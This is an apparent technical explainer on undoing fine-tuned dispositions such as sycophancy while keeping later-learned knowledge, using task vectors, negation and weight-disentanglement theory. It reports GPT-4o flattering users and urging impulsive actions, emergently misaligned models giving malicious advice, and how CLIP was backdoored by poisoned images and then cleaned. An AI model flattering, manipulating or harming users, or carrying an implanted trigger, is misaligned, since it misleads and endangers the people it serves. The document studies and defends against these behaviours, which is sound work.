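# Undoing a Neural Network's Fine-Tuned Dispositions While Keeping What It Has Learned

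## What is to be undone and what is to be kept

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Everything the network learns this way changes the same set of weights, so a chatbot's knowledge of chemistry and its habit of complimenting the user are stored in one long list of numbers, with nothing in the list to distinguish one from the other.

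During training, developers save copies of the network's weights, called checkpoints, and loading one restores the network exactly as it was at that moment. Developers first pre-train the large language models behind chatbots on an enormous body of text, then fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen set of data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's fine-tuning as supervised training on ideal answers followed by reinforcement learning, in which the network writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Fine-tuning can teach facts and skills, change dispositions, or, often, do both at once. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way across many inputs, such as flattery, caution or a persona.

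When a new disposition turns out badly, the obvious remedy is to load an older checkpoint. OpenAI did this in April 2025. On Friday 25 April it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT. By Sunday its staff could see that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. On Monday they began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much weight on short-term user feedback.

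The withdrawn update made the model flatter users, but it also carried candidate improvements to the model's use of memory and the freshness of its data, which users lost when OpenAI restored the old version. OpenAI could not trace the flattery to a single change. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have caused the problem. The loss was tolerable because the update was only days old. Undoing a year of further training would have been harder to accept.

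### Three checkpoints

The general problem needs three checkpoints. Let θ0 stand for the weights before the change of disposition, θ1 for the weights just after it, and θ2 for the weights after a later period in which the network has learned new facts and skills. Two differences connect them:

τ_d = θ1 − θ0 (the change of disposition)

τ_k = θ2 − θ1 (the later learning)

A difference of this kind is a task vector, the name that Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave to the weights after a fine-tuning minus the weights before it. The current network is then

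θ2 = θ0 + τ_d + τ_k

and full restoration, which puts θ0 back, removes both terms. Partial reversion is the attempt to remove the effect of τ_d and keep the effect of τ_k. In the GPT-4o case the flattery and the fresher data came in the same update, so no θ1 lay between them. The three-checkpoint version is the easier one, since a saved θ1 at least records where one change stopped and the other began.

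The same tradeoff would apply to a digital mind, a computer system with experiences or interests of its own, if it stored its memories in its weights. Fully restoring its earlier weights would remove an unwanted edit but also erase everything it had learned since, while partial reversion might preserve the memories.

Dispositions and knowledge are less clear-cut than their labels suggest. Many researchers, for example, have blamed sycophancy on preference training, the stage in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse responses. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests at every major training stage of three open models (OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B). The checkpoints from before preference training already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score of the checkpoints after it. Preference training raised the score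 in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. If these two checkpoints were θ0 and θ1, τ_d would contain rather little sycophancy to subtract. Undoing a change of disposition returns the model to the level of θ0, which may be high.

*InstructReplay* (2026) starts from the observation that fine-tuning a model on new facts worsens its general behaviour. The later learning in τ_k may therefore also include unintended changes in the model's manner, which even a perfect partial reversion would keep.

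### The reference model

What should a successful partial reversion look like? The natural answer is the network that would exist if the change of disposition had never happened and the later training had gone ahead anyway. Write A(θ, D) for the result of training from weights θ on data D, with D_d for the data that changed the disposition and D_k for the later data. Then

θ1 = A(θ0, D_d), θ2 = A(θ1, D_k), θ_ref = A(θ0, D_k)

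and θ_ref is the reference model. Other yardsticks mislead. A comparison with θ0 counts every new fact as an error. A comparison with θ2 shows how much an edit has altered the network, but not whether it altered the right things. Demanding that the disposition vanish altogether asks for more than an undoing, because θ0 may have had some of it and the later data may add some more. The reference model allows for all of this.

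If the network helped produce its own later training data, for instance through conversations with users, then D_k itself reflects the edit, since people talk differently to a flatterer. A reference model trained on the same D_k would inherit some of the edit's effects, so comparing against it would not reveal them.

The closest thing to a measured reference model comes from work on the related question of which training stage is responsible for a behaviour. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained networks in three stages, then returned to the checkpoint before one stage and ran only the stages after it, with the optimiser and learning-rate schedule reset. The effect of the skipped stage is the difference in performance between the original final network and the retrained one. This retraining was feasible because the networks were small: classifiers of digits,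 faces and chest X-rays, and a fine-tuned Gemma-3 model that detected toxic comments.

To avoid such retraining, they built an estimator that calculates a stage's effect from a detailed log of the training run, and they checked it against the retrained networks. On digits the estimates correlated with the truth at about 0.95. On faces the correlation was 0.84 for the last stage but only 0.55 for the first. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that grows exponentially with the number of training steps after the stage begins. This is discouraging for partial reversion, which by definition undoes an early stage. The X-ray measurements do not follow that pattern, however, since the last stage had the worst correlation of the three.

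Researchers in machine unlearning, who try to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model, use a very similar standard. In *Unmerge*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) define the ideal target as the model retrained from the same starting weights on only the data to be kept, and *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same definition. Hardly anyone has this model for a large network. In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) explain that retraining is expensive, the original data may be unavailable, and it may be impossible to trace a behaviour to particular data points. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) therefore looks for a measure that works without the retrained model. A developer who had the retrained model would use it instead of attempting a reversion, so it exists mainly in experiments where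 researchers train it on purpose.

Even then, one reference model is not quite enough, because two training runs on the same data with different random seeds end in different weights. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) therefore used ten image classifiers as the reference, all trained without the class of pictures to be forgotten. It compared the networks' internal representations on a similarity scale on which 1 means identical. On pictures of the missing class, a further retrained network scored 0.80 against the ten, which is about as close as an edited network could be expected to come. One popular unlearning method, SCRUB, produced a network that never recognised the forgotten class and got 99% of the other pictures right. This was a near-perfect match in outputs, but its internal similarity was 0.52. These were small image classifiers and the thing removed was a category,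 not a disposition, but the result shows that a network can match the reference in its outputs and still differ from it internally. Most experiments check only the outputs.

### Testing behaviour, knowledge and side effects

Without a reference model, researchers fall back on separate tests for the disposition, the later knowledge and everything else.

Testing a disposition takes many prompts and a way to grade free text, usually with another language model as judge. The result can depend heavily on the test, as it did with the three that Yang and colleagues used for sycophancy. In SycEval, the tester asks a mathematical or medical question, waits for a correct answer, then disputes it with increasingly forceful rebuttals and records whether the model gives way. In the test by Perez and colleagues, a user describes their own background and beliefs and asks the model to pick one of two positions.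 ELEPHANT uses requests for personal advice and counts answers that validate the user or accept a doubtful premise. Between pre-training and the end of supervised fine-tuning, all three models they tested became less sycophantic on SycEval and more sycophantic on the other two tests, so a reversion could easily succeed on one test and fail on another. An edit that destroys knowledge also disturbs SycEval's measurement of sycophancy, because a model can abandon a correct answer only if it had one.

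In many later experiments, the disposition to be removed is emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

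To measure misalignment, Wang and colleagues gave the model 44 prompts and had GPT-4o grade the answers for malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, used a common alternative. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had a judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. The coherence threshold keeps gibberish from a damaged network from being counted as malicious. Rao and colleagues' misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

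Later knowledge is easier to test, provided that the facts are new to the model. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) checked this by testing six base models before any fine-tuning, and they answered only 3.8% to 6.0% of the questions correctly. After training, it is worth testing more than recitation. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) separately scores the recall of single facts, questions that need several facts from different places, and inferences from them. It also samples several answers to the same question and counts a failure if any of them contains the superseded fact. *InstructReplay* cites evidence that forgetting after fine-tuning is often a shift in how the model responds rather than a loss of ability, so a low score may not mean that the knowledge was removed along with the disposition.

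Researchers check for side effects by testing the edited model on control tasks, where its performance should not change. Ilharco and colleagues used general image recognition for their vision models and predicting Wikipedia text for their language models. One of their comparisons shows why this check is needed. When they trained GPT-2 Large to get worse at producing toxic text, its rate of toxic output fell to zero, but its perplexity on the Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose from about 16 to more than ten billion. For newer language models, the controls are often standard tests such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on a broad range of subjects. *SPA* (2026) uses MMLU and three other tests to see what a model forgets as it takes in new documents.

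Controls that are far from what an edit targets make the edit look better than it is. Hu and colleagues took models that had unlearned the Harry Potter books and put a Harry Potter question and a question about another fantasy series in the same prompt. The models gave much less of the information they were supposed to keep than when they were asked the second question alone. The equivalent test for a partial reversion would be to ask about a newly learned fact in a conversation where the user insists on the wrong answer.

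### The methods in one formula each

One way to undo a disposition is to train θ2 further on examples of the earlier behaviour until that behaviour returns. This requires no formula beyond those of ordinary training. The other methods edit the weights directly.

Interpolation takes a weighted average of two checkpoints, weight by weight:

(1 − α)θ_a + αθ_b, with α between 0 and 1

Averaging the current network θ2 (as θ_a) with the old checkpoint θ0 (as θ_b) gives θ0 + (1 − α)(τ_d + τ_k). This shrinks the weight changes for the disposition, τ_d, and the knowledge, τ_k, by the same factor, and setting α = 1 restores the old checkpoint completely. If averaging still removes more of one than the other, that must be because behaviour depends nonlinearly on the weights.

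LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps a change separate from the start. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix W and train only a small addition to it:

W + BA

Here B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one, and their product has the same shape as W. The number of columns in B, the rank, can be as low as one or two. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size found in GPT-3, rank two means training about 49,000 numbers instead of 151 million. Together, B and A form an adapter. A developer can keep the adapter in its own file, or add BA to W and later recover W by subtracting BA. The recovery is exact as long as nobody has trained W since the addition. If the later knowledge went into W while the adapter was active, removing the adapter leaves weights that were trained to work with it.

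Model merging adds several task vectors to a common starting point:

θ + Σλ_iτ_i

where each λ_i sets the strength of one task vector. *Accurate and Efficient Low-Rank Model Merging in Core Space* (2025) gives this as the basic method, with one λ for all. Normally every τ_i comes from a fine-tuning that began at the same θ. In the three-checkpoint problem τ_k does not, since the later learning began at θ1.

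Negation subtracts a scaled task vector:

θ − λτ

Researchers usually pick λ by trying several values on held-out data. If θ0 and θ1 are both available, researchers can compute τ_d by subtracting one from the other; otherwise, they need a substitute. To make GPT-2 less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues first fine-tuned it on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting weight change from the original model. Tang and colleagues instead use the finished model's own weight change to compute what to subtract, without training a separate vector.

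Applied to θ1 with λ = 1, negation of τ_d gives back θ0 exactly. Applied to θ2 it gives θ0 + τ_k. The reference model is θ0 + τ_k*, where τ_k* is the change that the same later training would have made if it had started from θ0. Plain subtraction therefore misses the reference model by

τ_k* − τ_k

Every training step depends on the weights it starts from, so this gap is rarely zero. Whether it shows in the network's behaviour depends on how far the disposition and the knowledge affect its responses to different inputs.

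## Theory: when one weight change can be subtracted without disturbing another

For a model with only two weights, we can calculate by hand the gap τ_k* − τ_k between plain subtraction and the reference model.

### A model with two weights

Take a model that multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results:

y = w1x1 + w2x2

The model starts at θ0 = (0, 0), where it answers 0 to everything. Suppose training always makes the smallest change to the weights that gets the new example right, as gradient descent does in a linear model. The disposition is to answer 1 on the input (1, 0). Learning it moves the weights to θ1 = (1, 0), so τ_d = (1, 0).

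Suppose the later fact is that the input (0, 1) has the answer 3. Training on it moves the weights to θ2 = (1, 3), and subtracting τ_d leaves (0, 3). The resulting model still answers 3 on (0, 1), and it answers 0 on (1, 0), as the model at θ0 did. Training on the fact directly from θ0 would also have ended at (0, 3), so subtraction gives exactly the reference model in this example.

Now suppose the fact to be learned is that the input (1, 1) should give 3. At θ1 the model already outputs 1 on this input, because the weight that carries the disposition contributes to it, so training has to supply only the missing 2. The smallest update splits this equally between the weights and gives θ2 = (2, 1). Subtracting τ_d leaves (1, 1), which outputs 2 on the fact instead of 3 and still outputs 1 on (1, 0). The reference model, which never had the disposition, is (1.5, 1.5). It outputs 3 on the fact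 and 1.5 on (1, 0), because learning the fact also raises the output on (1, 0). Subtraction therefore took too much from both outputs, and the remaining 1 on (1, 0) doesn't show that the disposition was left in place.

For one later example with input x, the gap is

τ_k* − τ_k = x(τ_d·x)/(x·x)

The product τ_d·x is what the disposition adds to the model's answer on the later input. If it is zero, subtraction is exact. If not, the later training relied on that contribution, and subtraction takes it away again. With many later examples, all of which the model learns to fit, the gap is the part of τ_d that lies in the directions spanned by their inputs. Call that part Pτ_d. Then

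θ_ref = θ2 − (τ_d − Pτ_d)

In the example, Pτ_d is (0.5, 0.5), and subtracting the remainder, (0.5, −0.5), from (2, 1) gives (1.5, 1.5). So partial reversion always works in a linear model if the developer knows the later inputs and subtracts only the part of τ_d perpendicular to them. If the later inputs span every direction, that part is zero, because the later training has already overwritten the disposition.

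### Weight disentanglement

In a deep network the output is not a weighted sum of the inputs, so researchers state the condition in terms of what the network does. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, called it weight disentanglement. Let f(x; θ) be the output on input x with weights θ, and let each task t have a task vector τ_t and a set of inputs D_t, with no input in two sets. The network is weight disentangled if, for any strengths α_t in some range,

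f(x; θ0 + Σα_tτ_t) = f(x; θ0 + α_tτ_t) when x is in D_t

f(x; θ0 + Σα_tτ_t) = f(x; θ0) when x is in none of the sets

Each task vector then changes the output only on inputs of its own task, and a developer can add or remove it without affecting the others. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) describes this as the nonlinear analogue of updates that change separate coordinates, as in the first version of the two-weight example.

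To measure how far a network departs from the ideal, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues take two tasks and compute

ξ(α1, α2) = Σ_t E[dist(f(x; θ0 + α_tτ_t), f(x; θ0 + α1τ1 + α2τ2))]

where the average E runs over inputs x of task t. For a classifier, dist is 1 if the two networks give different labels and 0 if they agree. A low ξ means that adding the second task vector rarely changes an answer on the first task, and vice versa. It does not mean that the answers are right.

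They measured ξ on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. The error was small close to θ0 and rose once both strengths exceeded 1. Disentanglement seems to come from pre-training. They also fine-tuned randomly initialised networks of the smallest size on eight image tasks. These networks averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks, but adding the eight task vectors together gave a network with 5.5%, about the same as with no training. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) lists how pre-training produces disentanglement as an open question, and *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025) says it is unclear whether every kind of pre-training produces it.

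### The linearised regime

Close to θ0, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the network:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + (θ − θ0)·∇f(x; θ0)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ0) lists how much the output on x would change per unit change in each weight. The approximation is linear in the weights, though not in x. The gradient has the same role here that the input had in the two-weight model. The product of two such gradients, ∇f(x)·∇f(x′), is called the neural tangent kernel, and it measures how much a training step on x changes the output on x′. In the two-weight model, it is 0 for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and it is 1 for (1, 0) and (1, 1).

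Linearity is not enough for clean subtraction, as the second version of the example shows. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Task Arithmetic*, derived what else the linearised regime requires. For tasks A and B, the disentanglement error is zero when

τ_A·∇f(x_B; θ0) = 0 and τ_B·∇f(x_A; θ0) = 0

for all inputs x_A and x_B of the two tasks. Each task vector must be perpendicular to the gradients on the other task's inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to bring this about, and *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) concludes that neither standard nor linearised task vectors can be relied on for it.

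Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether real fine-tuning stays in the linearised regime by plugging the task vectors of normally fine-tuned CLIP models into the Taylor expansion. If the approximation held, accuracy would have stayed the same. It fell considerably on single tasks, and for the sum of eight task vectors it fell from 71.4% to 57.1% in the smallest model. Real fine-tuning therefore uses curvature that the expansion leaves out, and *Model Merging* (2026) attributes much of the interference between task vectors to this curvature. The approximation is better for short fine-tuning, when the task vector is close to a multiple of the gradient at θ0.

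Yet the linearised models were better at forgetting. When the researchers subtracted a task vector while keeping 95% of the accuracy on a control task, the smallest normal model got 24.0% right on the task it was meant to forget, and its linearised version got 14.8%. Fine-tuning the linearised model directly lowered this to 10.9%.

### Theorems on negation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, proved results that do not assume linearity. The price is a very simple network, a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each task is a yes-or-no question about a string of tokens. A token can carry the task's pattern μ, its opposite −μ, or something irrelevant, and the right answer depends on whether μ or −μ is more common. The correlation between two tasks is

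α = μ1·μ2

which runs from −1 to 1. Tasks are unrelated if α is 0, aligned if it is positive and contradictory if it is negative. The merged network is θ0 + τ_1 + λτ_2, with both task vectors trained separately from θ0.

The first theorem, on addition, shows that the merged network does well on both tasks if α is at least 0 and λ is at least 1 − α + β, where β is a small constant. Aligned tasks need less of the second vector because the first already provides part of the change the second task requires. For contradictory tasks, no λ gives good results on both.

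The second theorem gives conditions under which the network fails at task 2 and keeps task 1:

- If the tasks are unrelated, any λ of 0 or less works, though the error on task 1 can grow with the size of λ.
- If they are contradictory, λ must be negative but no lower than a limit of order −1/α².
- If they are aligned, the theorem covers only small values of λ from 0 upwards, and only when α is not too close to 1.

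To apply this theorem to reversion, let task 1 be the later knowledge and task 2 the disposition. The network with both has λ = 1, and subtracting the disposition once gives λ = 0. That is the network trained on task 1 alone, which is the reference model, so perfect reversion is trivial when the vectors are trained separately. The theorem also shows how far below zero λ can go before the knowledge degrades, and that the reference model itself may have the disposition if the two tasks are aligned.

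Li and colleagues checked the pattern on a vision transformer that had to tell odd digits from even ones. The digits were red or green, and varying the correlation between colour and parity made two tasks unrelated, aligned or contradictory. For unrelated tasks, the best λ was −0.6, which gave 95.0% accuracy on the task to be kept and 50.3%, about chance, on the task to be forgotten. For aligned tasks, the best λ was 0, and the network still got 90.5% on the task it was meant to forget. For contradictory tasks, λ = −1 reduced accuracy on the forgotten task to 5.0%. This meets the theorem's criterion for success, but a network that is wrong 95% of the time on a two-way question has reversed its answers. Subtracting a disposition such as flattery could similarly make a network contrarian.

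The proofs also cover rank-one approximations of the task vectors, so low-rank changes such as LoRA adapters need not behave differently. But the theory assumes random starting weights, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that task arithmetic failed in full-sized vision networks trained from random weights. The theorems explain how correlation between tasks affects task arithmetic, but little of what pre-training contributes.

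### Linear mode connectivity

Two networks are linearly mode connected if every weighted average of their weights performs about as well as they do. The loss, the error that training reduces, can be pictured as the height of a landscape with the weights as coordinates. Connected networks lie in the same valley, with no ridge on the straight line between them. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term. According to the summary in *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022), it also found that copies of a large vision network end in the same valley if they share the first few passes through the training data.

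Averaging two networks with a ridge between them can greatly reduce accuracy. *The Elastic Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) reports tests on pairs of pruned 32-layer image networks whose layout came from a smaller network. Averaging a pair lowered accuracy by at most 8.72% when the smaller network had 20 layers, but by up to 69.72% when it had 14. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) cites a proof that networks separated by such a ridge rely on dissimilar mechanisms.

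Checkpoints from one fine-tuning history share all of their pre-training, which gives some reason to expect them to lie in one valley. This helps interpolation more than negation. The average of θ0 and θ2 lies on the line between them, where connectivity guarantees a low loss. Subtraction gives θ0 + θ2 − θ1, the fourth corner of a parallelogram whose other corners are the three checkpoints. This point lies outside the triangle they form, so connectivity between them doesn't guarantee a low loss there. We also can't tell from a low loss along a line where on it the disposition disappears, or whether a particular fact disappears first.

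### Training for disentanglement

If ordinary fine-tuning does not produce perpendicular task vectors, adding a penalty during training can push them closer to perpendicular. Yoshida and colleagues fine-tune the linearised network with a penalty on the square of (θ − θ0)·∇f(x; θ0), averaged over inputs x from the other tasks. The penalty requires those inputs but not their labels. In tests on pairs of image tasks, pairs with a smaller product also lost less accuracy when merged, with correlations between −0.61 and −0.84 depending on model size.

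Keeping every other task's data is often impractical. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) replaces the data with a precomputed summary of the gradients. The exact summary is a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, which is far too large to store, so the method approximates it layer by layer with products of small matrices. Computing the approximations for eight image tasks took about four minutes, using 128 examples per task.

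Both methods are designed for linearised networks, which take two to three times as long to run. *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an ordinary network to imitate the internal activations of a linearised one as both learn the task. Its method, DELTA, also penalises changes that would affect how the network processes a large, general collection of images or text, so the developer need not know the other tasks in advance. The finished network runs at normal speed, but training takes three times as long. Removing the penalty hurt performance more than removing the imitation, so confining each change to its own inputs is apparently more important than making it linear.

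They also compared the methods at negation on eight image tasks. The figures show the accuracy left on the forgotten task, so lower is better.

| How the task vector was trained | Small model (ViT-B/32) | Large model (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 48.4% | 65.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.4% | 18.1% |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Linearised, with the penalty of Yoshida and colleagues | 3.0% | 1.8% |
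| Linearised, with the penalty of Porrello and colleagues | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| DELTA | 9.6% | 11.7% |

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that, in the linearised regime, two tasks are disentangled if they depend on separate internal features of the network. Real tasks share features, so the researchers add a penalty that makes the columns of each weight update perpendicular to one another, which tends to make different task vectors perpendicular too. The penalty needs neither linearisation nor data from other tasks. Added to ordinary fine-tuning, it cut accuracy on forgotten tasks from 25.1% to 18.6% in one model but only from 20.3% to 19.5% in another. The researchers cite the nearly perpendicular columns of CLIP's weight matrices as a sign that pre-training already separates features, but this is weak evidence because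 random vectors with many coordinates are also nearly perpendicular.

These benchmarks subtract a task vector from θ0, which never contained it, and count the lowest remaining accuracy as best, so they reward something slightly different from reversion. Yoshida and colleagues note that the ideal strength of subtraction would be infinite if there were no interference. For undoing a change, it would be exactly 1. The benchmarks are still useful for showing how far the weights can be moved in a direction before other abilities suffer. But a developer has to train the disposition in this way from the start, before knowing whether anyone will want to remove it.

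Yoshida and colleagues also tested a more practical method, training eight tasks in sequence and penalising each one only for interference with those before it. The merged network reached 83.6% accuracy, compared with 84.5% when each task's training took all the others into account and 74.3% with no penalty. A developer who has saved some of the inputs used to train the disposition could similarly penalise later learning for interfering with the disposition's weight change.

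### Later learning on top of the disposition

Most of this theory assumes that all task vectors start from θ0, but τ_k starts from θ1. The later training may therefore have built on the disposition, as it did with the input (1, 1). Even if τ_d and a hypothetical τ_k* are disentangled, the actual τ_k may differ from τ_k*.

The requirement of separate inputs is also hard to meet. A car classifier and a digit classifier receive different images, but a chatbot trained to flatter will flatter users who ask about chemistry it has recently learned. Both weight changes should then affect the answer, one its tone and the other its content, and the definition of weight disentanglement does not cover this case. The linearised conditions also use the gradients at θ0, which resemble the current network's gradients less as later learning continues.

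Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, do analyse removal after further training. In their setting a network learns a series of tasks, and each stage starts from the previous weights w_prev and minimises the loss on the new data plus a penalty for moving away:

loss(w) + (κ/2)‖w − w_prev‖²

The target is the network that would have resulted from the same series without the unwanted task, which is the reference model again. Differentiating this rule shows what happens to an earlier change. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the later loss, a small shift τ_d in the starting weights becomes a shift of about Mτ_d in the final weights, where

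M = κ(H + κI)⁻¹

and I is the identity matrix. The quantity to subtract from θ2 is therefore Mτ_d instead of τ_d. In directions that the later data constrain strongly, M is close to zero and little of the original change survives. In directions that they leave alone, M is 1 and all of it does. As κ shrinks towards zero in the two-weight model, Mτ_d becomes τ_d − Pτ_d, the corrected subtraction from before.

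Hu, Duan and Zhang compare two ways to approach the target. The first, which needs fewer resources, leaves the weights as they are and adds enough random noise to hide the difference from the retrained network. It relies on later training to remove the old task's influence, so it does badly when the task is recent. The second uses second derivatives to estimate the retrained network. It is considerably more accurate but requires storing more information. Their analysis also shows that measures that stop a network from forgetting old tasks can make it harder to remove one of them. For the same reason, a network that retains what it has learned through later training may also retain unwanted edits.

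Nobody can compute H in full for a large language model, but some methods approximate the correction by removing from τ_d whatever overlaps with the knowledge to be kept. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes one such method, Lizzo and Heck's UNLEARN. A developer identifies the weight directions of the unwanted task and of related tasks, makes the unwanted task's directions perpendicular to the others, and subtracts a mixture of the original and corrected versions. The mixture sets the balance between thorough removal and protection of the related tasks.

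Tang and colleagues work with the inputs to each layer, because every gradient step changes a layer's weights only in the directions of that layer's inputs. They look for a weight change that accounts for the network's response to the unwanted data, and penalize any effect on the inputs from the data to be kept. Nearly all of the method's advantage over simply projecting out the unwanted directions came from this penalty. They trained their networks on both kinds of data together, so the experiments do not test learning that comes after an earlier change.

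The method also shows, before any edit, whether the two sets of inputs overlap too much to separate. The extreme case is a random selection of individual training images, which have no directions of their own. Whether a disposition such as flattery has its own directions in a large language model has to be measured.

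## Experiments that subtract a behaviour from the weights

Researchers use the word negation for two different operations. In one, they fine-tune a model to show a behaviour and subtract the resulting task vector from the model they started with:

θ0 − λτ_d

The starting model, θ0, never had this fine-tuning, so there is nothing to undo. The new model lies on the straight line through the fine-tuned model and θ0, on the far side of θ0. This extrapolation should give a model with less of the behaviour than the starting model had.

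In the other operation, researchers subtract the vector from a model that contains it:

θ1 − λτ_d or θ2 − λτ_d

Only subtraction from θ2 is an attempt at partial reversion, because subtraction from θ1 just gives back θ0. The best-known results come from extrapolation. They show that a direction in weight space can control a behaviour, but not that anyone can remove the behaviour from a model that has learned it.

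### Subtracting from a model that never had the training

Ilharco and colleagues introduced negation in 2022 as extrapolation, moving the weights from the original model in the direction opposite to fine-tuning. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, such as recognising cars, traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite pictures, and subtracted each task vector from the original CLIP. They used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in general categories, as the control task. In the largest model, average accuracy on the task to be forgotten fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.5% to 72.9%.

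To check that the direction mattered, they also tried a random vector of the same size in every layer. It lowered ImageNet accuracy to the same 72.9% but left accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9%. Training the model to get the target tasks wrong lowered accuracy on them to 3.9%, but also reduced ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%.

The effect varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Accuracy on scenes fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%, and removing the ImageNet categories that overlapped with the scenes made little difference. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, well below the 10% that guessing would give, so the edited model tended to avoid the right answer, as Li and colleagues' transformer did.

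Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic comments raised the share of toxic output to 57%. The researchers then subtracted the task vector from the original model and sampled 1,000 continuations of a phrase chosen to provoke toxic text. A classifier rated 0.8% of them toxic, compared with 4.8% for the original model, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, the more obvious remedy, gave 1.8% toxic output and a perplexity of 17.2.

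Negation worked best on tasks where fine-tuning had greatly improved the model. Ilharco and colleagues suspect that a small improvement gives a less clear direction to move in, and they list as a limitation that it is harder to remove a behaviour the model already shows strongly. This would be a problem for a developer who has not saved θ0 and θ1 and can only train a flattering model to flatter even more, then subtract the difference.

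### Removing an implanted response

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, subtracted a behaviour from models that did contain it. The behaviour was a backdoor, a response that an attacker implants by slipping doctored examples into the training data. The researchers altered 3% of the training images with a small patch, a layer of noise or a slight warping, and gave them all the same wrong label. Fine-tuning CLIP on the mixture taught it useful classes and the backdoor in a single run, so there was no checkpoint between learning one and learning the other.

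They therefore had to estimate the vector. They took the finished model θ_b, fine-tuned it further on 2,000 images that all carried the pattern and the wrong label, and called the result θ_b+t. Then they computed

τ̂ = θ_b+t − θ_b

and subtracted a multiple of it:

θ_b − λτ̂

The further training strengthens the implanted response and little else, so moving the opposite way should weaken it.

The experiments covered three patterns on three image collections. Subtraction cut the share of images on which the pattern produced the attacker's label from at least 91% to at most 2%. The reduction was over 98% in eight of the nine combinations and 97.9% in the ninth, and the models kept about 96% of their accuracy on normal images.

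That last figure is less impressive as a measure of retained learning, because CLIP could already recognise many of the images before fine-tuning. On ImageNet with the patch, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 59.6% to 67.2%, and the subtraction lowered it to 63.9%, a loss of 44% of the gain. The model kept 96% of the gain in the best case, the CIFAR-100 collection with the warping, and an average of 82% over the nine combinations.

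Before negation, the models gave the implanted response almost every time, and Ilharco and colleagues expected negation to be difficult in such cases. It still worked, perhaps because further training kept strengthening the response after its success rate could rise no further. Using more patterned images than usual brought no clear improvement. Abdelraheem and colleagues conclude that identifying exactly what to remove matters more than having a lot of data.

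They also tried the method without knowing the pattern, using a program that reconstructs a likely pattern from the model itself. In the smaller of two CLIP models, this reduced the success rate of three attacks to below 1%, but the program could not detect a fourth. In the larger model, one attack still succeeded 15% of the time. A developer who no longer had the data behind a disposition could similarly collect examples of it from the model's own answers. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) proposes skipping the extra fine-tuning as well, and looks for weight directions for traits such as good and evil that developers can add or subtract directly.

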